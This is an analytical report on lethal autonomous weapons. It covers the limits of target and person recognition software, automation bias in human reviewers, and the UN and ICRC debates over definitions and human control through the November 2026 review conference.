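In a war, tanks will appear against backgrounds that were not in the training images. Shaya measured how such a change affects accuracy using a newer image collection, ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. A network trained on two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, correctly identified 96.8 per cent of new images from those settings, but only 22.8 per cent of images from the factory, urban and woodland settings it had not seen before. Blacking out the background raised the lower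 figure to 30.8 per cent, so the background caused some of the errors, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. A model first trained on about 180,000 radar images did worse, at 16.8 per cent.

Recognition accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even a fairly small change of angle can alter which parts of a target reflect radar most strongly. Shaya trained networks on images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent when tested at that angle.

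Another of Shaya's experiments tested the effect of gaps in the available images, which real target libraries also have. The network had images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but images of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten correctly in 9 per cent of their images and mistook them for one of the 30 well-covered types in 89.5 per cent. A force with many images of enemy launchers but few of local lorries therefore risks having its software misidentify lorries as launchers.

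Shaya describes these mistakes as confident, but the experiment recorded only which name the network chose, not how high it scored the match. The network also had to choose one of 40 names, whereas a weapon with a strict threshold might hold fire on some of the same images. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever the library has nothing from a similar angle. This is sensible and easy to implement, since the system already has its own viewing angle, but a weapon without access to an analyst would have to break off the attack.

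The exact figures deserve caution because this is a single-author preprint, the harder tests used civilian vehicles, and the angle tests were limited to 230 images per type. Choosing among 40 similar vehicles is also harder than telling a tank from a car, so 22.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often a weapon would be right. But the large drop in accuracy in new settings is probably real, since other networks scored only 12.9 to 33.6 per cent when the ATRNet-STAR team ran the same test.

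An army could collect more images, although it may struggle to get them for enemy equipment. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that military datasets are often small and sensitive, and that public sources offer little variety. The army could instead use a model trained on civilian images, but *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that such models may perform poorly on military vehicles.

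### Camouflage and disguise

Camouflage can cause software to misidentify a vehicle even when it does not hide it. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test with 24 training images for each of 15 military vehicles, seven of which also appear under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage. Most of the camouflaged pictures are close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicle is easy to find but hard to identify. Six of the seven have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks. They include the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, which could easily be on opposite sides, so software that correctly detected a tank might still select a friendly one as its target. These ground-level pictures are a poor guide to what a drone's camera records from above.

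An attacker can also disguise a weapon as something harmless. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examined uncrewed boats that approach a ship or port to attack it. Patterned patches on the hull, designed to confuse recognition software, prevented the software from detecting the boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts but never made it classify the boat as benign. Physical disguise was more effective and could defeat both a camera check and a radar check for the presence of an object.

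Reifschneider then tested whether movement would reveal the disguised boats, by combining recorded tracks of ordinary vessels with simulated attack runs. Among boats labelled as recreational that headed straight for their target at 15 to 20 knots, a check on closing speed flagged 94 to 95 per cent within four nautical miles, while a check on the boat's speed alone flagged 12 per cent. This supports relying more on a target's behaviour, as the Phalanx does, than on its appearance.

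But flagging a boat that failed either check produced false alarms for 12.3 per cent of recreational traffic. If that rate held in a harbour with 1,000 pleasure boats and one attacker, the system would wrongly flag about 123 pleasure boats. A patrol could hail them or watch them for longer, but an autonomous gun that fired on every flagged boat would be unusable there.

A decoy makes something worthless look like a target. Shaya did not test decoys, but a network that relies partly on an object's surroundings might accept a fairly crude one if the enemy put it in the kind of field where targets usually appear.

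### Recognising a person from the air

A weapon with a list of names has to match a stored record of a person to someone filmed from above. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which ten teams attempted a similar task. The organisers filmed 371 people at ground level, then filmed them in different clothes from drones at heights of 5.8 to 120 metres. Given drone video, the best team's software ranked the right person first in 37.77 per cent of searches and in the top ten in 75.31 per cent.

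The reverse search, which starts from the ground video and looks through drone footage, is closer to a hunt for a named man. The best software's first choice was right 69.66 per cent of the time, which is more impressive but still wrong about three times in ten.

Recognition generally gets worse with height, because a person fills fewer pixels and details of the face and clothing disappear. In *AG-VPReID* (2025), the system's first choice was right 80.66 per cent of the time at 15 metres and 53 per cent at 120 metres. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) reports 36 per cent at 10 metres and 15.9 per cent at 15 metres. The two results at 15 metres differ by a factor of about five, so a buyer can learn very little from a manufacturer's single accuracy figure for recognition from a drone.

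These scores also do not measure how often the software would mistake a stranger for someone on its list, which matters a great deal in an attack. Software that ranks stored people always puts somebody first, even if the person in view is not on the list, and most people in a town would not be on it. A weapon would need a threshold below which it treats a face or figure as unknown.

### How many matches would be right

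Even much better software, which would match 95 per cent of real targets and only 1 per cent of everything else, could still be wrong in half its matches, for the same reason that the launcher-hunting weapon did badly among many lorries. The table applies these rates to a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, and to a group of 100 vehicles, 90 of them hostile. The last two rows assume that changed conditions have cut detection to 60 per cent and raised false alarms to 5 per cent.

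| Population and error rates | Correct matches | Mistaken matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, 95% detection and 1% false alarms | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Vehicles, 95% detection and 1% false alarms | 85.5 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Town, 60% detection and 5% false alarms | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Vehicles, 60% detection and 5% false alarms | 54 | 0.5 | 99% |

In the town, 99 of the 9,900 civilians (1 per cent) are mistakenly matched as targets. Even the worse software does well with the vehicles, although it misses 36 of the 90 hostile ones.

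The vehicle result depended more on the commander than on the software, because the commander had to find an area where nine in ten vehicles were hostile and keep civilian traffic out.

For nine in ten matches in the town to be right at the same detection rate, the software could mistakenly match only about one civilian in 940. Adding a second check might be easier than reducing errors that far. If the second check also detected 95 per cent of fighters and mistakenly matched 1 per cent of civilians, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 90 fighters and one civilian would remain matched. A human reviewer could in theory provide that second check, but only by judging the evidence independently of the software.

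### Whether people correct the machine

*Automation bias* is excessive reliance on a machine's output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

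When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance that participants would change their answer rose from 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The differences are modest, however, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they had got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance.

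Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently from the general public. They then helped to show that future officers might. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. (Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the advice was right.)

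The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that military training explains the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets were volunteers, they took the survey three years after the civilians, and they were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the civilians' 52 per cent. The gap in following wrong advice still remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

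Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds analysed, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a sign of aversion to algorithms. That figure is questionable because the rounds analysed probably include many in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The calculation uses 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice.

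People sometimes wrongly overrule a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, by their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. As an example of people wrongly accepting a machine's output, Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile's automated identification systems contributed to three deaths.

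### When reviewers cannot check the evidence

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Its participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave a random opinion on the same question, and participants decided whether to fire a missile.

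When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent and from 65 to 41.3 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance hardly mattered. Participants still changed their minds 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine displayed its opinion in a text box.

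The cadets' 8 per cent is much lower than these rates partly because the studies counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the cadets' figure includes rounds in which the wrong advice matched the cadet's own earlier answer. The tasks also differed. Kahn and colleagues analysed only rounds in which enough of the aircraft was visible for participants to check the advice against a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants could check it only against their memory. Those who switched to the advised answer had been less sure of their first answers.

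A reviewer who sees a clear picture of a launcher is more like the cadet, while one who sees only a name and a score is probably more like Holbrook's participants. That second reviewer may be worse off than the participants, because he or she has no first impression to defend.

People may not accurately report how much they defer to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received a robot's advice on a military dilemma, and none said that they had followed it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may well be warier of a machine's moral advice than of its target identifications, but researchers cannot tell from written explanations how much the advice influenced participants.

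### Time pressure and realism

Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds could have both less time and a more hidden aircraft. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) isolates time pressure better, although its task comes from pathology. When 28 participants had to hurry, their average score for reliance on the AI's suggestions rose from 0.48 to 0.54. People with more clinical experience relied on the suggestions less. The effect of time pressure was small, and the participants did not face the dangers of combat.

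Trained targeting staff might do better than Holbrook's participants, because experience and a personal stake in the result may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, while several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. Holbrook and colleagues also say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats.

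The experiments also differ from an attack in other ways that make their results too optimistic. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which Holbrook and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce overtrust. An officer who receives a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong unusually often. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more mistakes of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has correctly approved 200 launchers in a row may check the next picture too briefly to notice that it shows a crane.

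The experiments can still give a rough idea of what review might achieve in the town of 10,000 people. Suppose reviewers approve all 95 correctly matched fighters. If they also approve 8 per cent of the 99 mistaken matches, as the cadets' result might suggest, about eight civilians stay on the list and 92 per cent of its entries are correct. If they approve 58 per cent of the mistaken matches, as in Holbrook's first experiment, about 57 civilians stay on the list and only 62 per cent are correct.

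One analyst would need about 32 hours to review all 194 matches at ten minutes each. At the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each Lavender target, the review would take just over an hour. However, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong.

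## What states and the Red Cross would permit

No treaty sets out how much control people must keep over the choice of targets. Governments have discussed this at the United Nations since 2014, in recent years through a Group of Governmental Experts. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text. Agreed wording must be acceptable to Russia, the United States and Austria alike, so it tends to be broad.

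Much of the drafting has concerned which weapons the rules would cover. Any special limits that states later agreed on would not apply to weapons outside the definition, but the ordinary law of armed conflict still would.

### Whether "identify" is separate from "select"

In its first formally agreed conclusion, in 2019, the group made autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" an essential characteristic of these weapons. Sari traces the wording through later drafts, in which states kept changing their minds about whether "identify" should be separate from "select" and whether a weapon must perform every listed function itself.

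| Text | Functions without human intervention | "Identify" separate? | All functions required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 conclusion | Identification, selection or engagement | Yes | No |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Yes | Engagement and at least one other |
| May 2025 | Select and engage | No | Yes |
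| December 2025 and June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | Yes | Yes |

If the definition joins its tasks with "or", a homing missile that recognises a ship a person picked might count as autonomous. The August 2024 draft was broader still and included systems that only support these tasks. Read literally, that clause might have covered decision-support software, but it lasted only about ten weeks. In early 2025 the delegations that wanted "and" cited the 2019 conclusion in support, but Sari points out that the conclusion uses "or".

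The present wording of the definition includes the "and" that its supporters wanted. Under this wording, a drone that finds six tanks and waits for an officer to pick one is not an autonomous weapon. That seems right, because the officer makes the individual choice. But the drone would also fall outside the definition if the officer spent only two seconds choosing.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed "identify" in May 2025, arguing that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and that merging them could cover weapons the group had never meant to discuss. The ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection since 2015, now proposed restoring the word and defining it as scanning an environment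 and matching a person or object against a predetermined target profile. The group restored the word in December but left out the definition.

That omission could matter a good deal, because Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates. It can mean detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, building the profile beforehand, or classifying it in law as a military objective. A Harpy identifies radars by matching them to a profile, but it arguably doesn't identify them in the legal sense, because people decided in advance that hostile radars were military objectives. A government could therefore choose the legal meaning to keep such a weapon outside the rules.

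### Subparagraph 1A

Restoring "identify" also let manufacturers argue that the Harpy does not perform every function itself, because the people who compile its library do part of the identifying. Subparagraph 1A blocks this argument. Its original version, a single sentence in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), allowed a weapon to count as autonomous even if a human operator set "the parameters of the target(s)".

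In March 2026 some delegations worried that this was too broad and would cover existing homing and fire-and-forget missiles. The chair added an exemption that month, and its wording changed further before the June version. Under that version, a weapon can still count as autonomous even if a human designed or programmed the set of potential targets or their characteristics, but it is exempt when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

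A set of potential targets is hard to distinguish from a specific group. The chair explained the difference on the record just before the group adopted its final report in September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A specific group is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system determines what to attack within a category, that category does not qualify for the exemption.

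Weapons that use a signature library are easy to classify. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the June text because its crew chooses a type of radar and the weapon finds a radar of that type.

A list of named people is much harder to classify. A commander might load 40 faces into a loitering munition and send it over a town. The 40 people are a human-made set of potential targets, which would keep the munition within the definition. But the commander also picked each of them, which sounds like determining a specific group. The best test is probably who will actually be attacked. A munition with one warhead will strike one of the 40, and its software determines which, so the commander has not determined the specific target. The exemption fits better if the list has only one face.

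Even after a commander chooses a target, software has to find the right person. The best program in the drone-footage competition ranked the wrong person first about three times in ten. The exemption depends on whom the commander chose, so a weapon could qualify for it and still kill someone else. The June wording also sets no minimum amount of human thought, so an officer who approved a name from a Lavender-style list after 20 seconds could claim to have determined the target.

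"All members of this unit" could describe either a particular formation or a target profile. If a drone crew watches a platoon at a crossroads and directs a weapon at it, the crew has picked a particular formation, much as in the chair's example. If the order covers everyone wearing the badge of a brigade spread over 30 kilometres, the badge is a target profile and the weapon finds the people who fit it. The chair's explanation suggests treating the badge as a category. But the June wording sets no limit on a group's size or spread, so a government might call the whole brigade a formation.

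A sensible test, which states have not adopted, would be whether the personnel knew at launch where the members were and could tell them from others nearby. This test would also help with the tanks that scatter before a swarm arrives. Once the swarm looks for anything that resembles them, it is searching for members of a category.

### What the group agreed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, quote the agreed definition, which covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by the human operating it. They think this is too broad because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so the definition would include systems designed to attack only objects.

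Calling it an agreed definition is correct but slightly overstates its status. The chair described it as a working characterisation, and Turkey stated for the record that it was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings.

The chair also explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. The exemption depends instead on what personnel do in a particular attack. An anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar would seem to qualify, but the same missile set to attack any radar of that type would not. Such an exemption could work in rules about using weapons, but it would be awkward in rules about making or exporting them, because the manufacturer doesn't know which settings a crew will choose.

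### Human judgment and control

Meeting the definition does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. Drafts of the text required an appropriate level of human judgment and control over such a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group's last session, lists what draft paragraph 36 meant by this. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, so that a human could assess compliance with legal duties and ethical considerations. Restrictions would apply to the type of target, the time, the area, the scale of the operation and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and it would have to be possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

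The rule on changing parameters bears most directly on real-time updates. It would have stopped a weapon from loosening its own profile to keep finding launchers under camouflage nets. But it is doubtful that the rule survived in full. On the last day, Turkey recorded its view that paragraph 36D allowed autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system modifying its mission parameters among the elements that were absent and needed more discussion, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

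Human Rights Watch had also asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American delegation had reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" in March and suggested "good faith human judgment and care". Turkey used the phrase "control and human judgment" on the last day of the September session, and the United States used it at the preparatory meeting a week later. In that word order, "human" can be read as describing only the judgment, so a government could argue that software may supply some of the control. Italy said that the human element could be exercised directly or indirectly.

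Panama complained that the final report lacked operational guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. This gap is serious because one commander might send a Harpy over an empty ridge for 20 minutes, another might send one over a populated valley for nine hours, and both could describe their level of control as appropriate. The list in paragraph 36 contains no figure for judging either claim.

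Some vagueness is hard to avoid, since a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile needs different supervision from a munition that can circle for hours. Russia wants to leave the specific forms and methods of control to each state, which goes too far if the aim is a common standard. States could agree that someone must set a flight-time limit before launch without agreeing on what the limit should be. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group had already concluded in 2023, three years earlier, that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

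### The Red Cross's proposals

In May 2021, the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also proposed prohibiting those designed or used to apply force directly against people.

Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits. They could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as radars and warships. Forces could use them only where there were no civilians or civilian objects, and would have to restrict the duration, area and scale of their use so that a human could exercise judgment and control over a specific attack. Forces would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. These limits support the ICRC's view that people should complete the legal assessment before activation.

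The word "directly" matters because a weapon that recognises tanks targets the tank, even though it will kill the crew inside. The same soldiers would have complete protection from autonomous attack once they climbed out. Protecting soldiers only when they are on foot fits the evidence about recognition fairly well, because a tank is military by nature and does not look like a civilian, while a person on foot may be a medic, a farmer or a soldier who is surrendering.

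The ban on attacking people would cover even soldiers in uniform, although stored data is far better suited to identifying them than to identifying civilians who are taking part in the fighting. A government could reasonably object that a trench occupied only by enemy troops poses little risk of mistaken identity. The ICRC would answer that some of those troops may be wounded or trying to surrender, and that the decision to kill a person should not rest on a sensor match. Better software might weaken the first argument but would not affect the second.

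Ahead of the November conference, the UN human rights office also warned that without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A ban might reduce the number of such weapons that states and companies make and sell, even though criminals would not obey it.

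Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that these weapons already offer large advantages under humanitarian law, but gave no example. India objected more mildly, warning against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research and pointing out that states face different security conditions.

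Support for a treaty is easier to count than support for the ICRC's bans. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that 42 states declared themselves ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the convention's parties, just over half. But the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and Human Rights Watch was still asking for such a ban in September, so a state could endorse negotiations on this text and oppose the ICRC's central proposal.

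### The American directive

The United States has a written policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change. The January 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Pentagon does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. Senior officials must usually approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

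One of the exceptions to the review covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden attack, but only if they select materiel targets, such as missiles or drones, and not people. American policy therefore also treats people differently from objects, but it requires senior officials to review weapons that would select people, whereas the ICRC wants to prohibit them.

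The exemption in subparagraph 1A is close to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets. The American test depends on what the weapon is intended to engage, whereas the UN group chose to base its test on what the weapon is capable of engaging. The table applies all three approaches to weapons with no further human check after launch.

| Instruction to the weapon | June 2026 UN text | ICRC proposals | US directive |
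|---|---|---|---|
| Attack any radar in a signature library | Autonomous | Allowed within limits, away from civilians | Autonomous, usually with senior review |
| Attack any one of 40 named people | Probably autonomous | Banned | Arguably semi-autonomous |
| Attack the platoon the crew is watching | Probably exempt | Banned if the weapon picks out the soldiers | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack anyone wearing the brigade's badge | Autonomous, unless a brigade counts as a specific group | Banned | Autonomous, unless a brigade counts as a specific target group |

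Sari's paper, with sources checked in August, and Lundgren and Wood's November draft both still use the directive's January 2023 definition. If the review the White House ordered has since produced a new version, the American column may need correcting.

### The review conference of November 2026

When the group presented its report in September, every government that discussed human control, including Russia, endorsed it in some form, but they disagreed about what should happen next. Austria, South Africa and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and Austria regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland also favoured negotiating a binding instrument, but was willing to combine it with political commitments. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but was ready to settle for whatever could win consensus.

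The United States asked for several more years, more meetings, and subgroups on legal and technical questions to work out in more detail how existing rules apply. This could be useful, since the group did not finish its work on how to review a weapon after someone modifies it, but it would also put off the question of binding rules. Turkey was blunter, stating for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. Panama thought five days of meetings would be enough if the group was only going to repeat ten years of discussion.

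The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" and gave the work another two years. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations.

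Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the mandate's choice of verb supports that criticism. Still, the conference president, Julien Thoni, described a fairly concrete task. States are to clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, and they could use that work to decide whether a weapon may select individual people. But the convention works by consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block binding rules by refusing them again in 2028.
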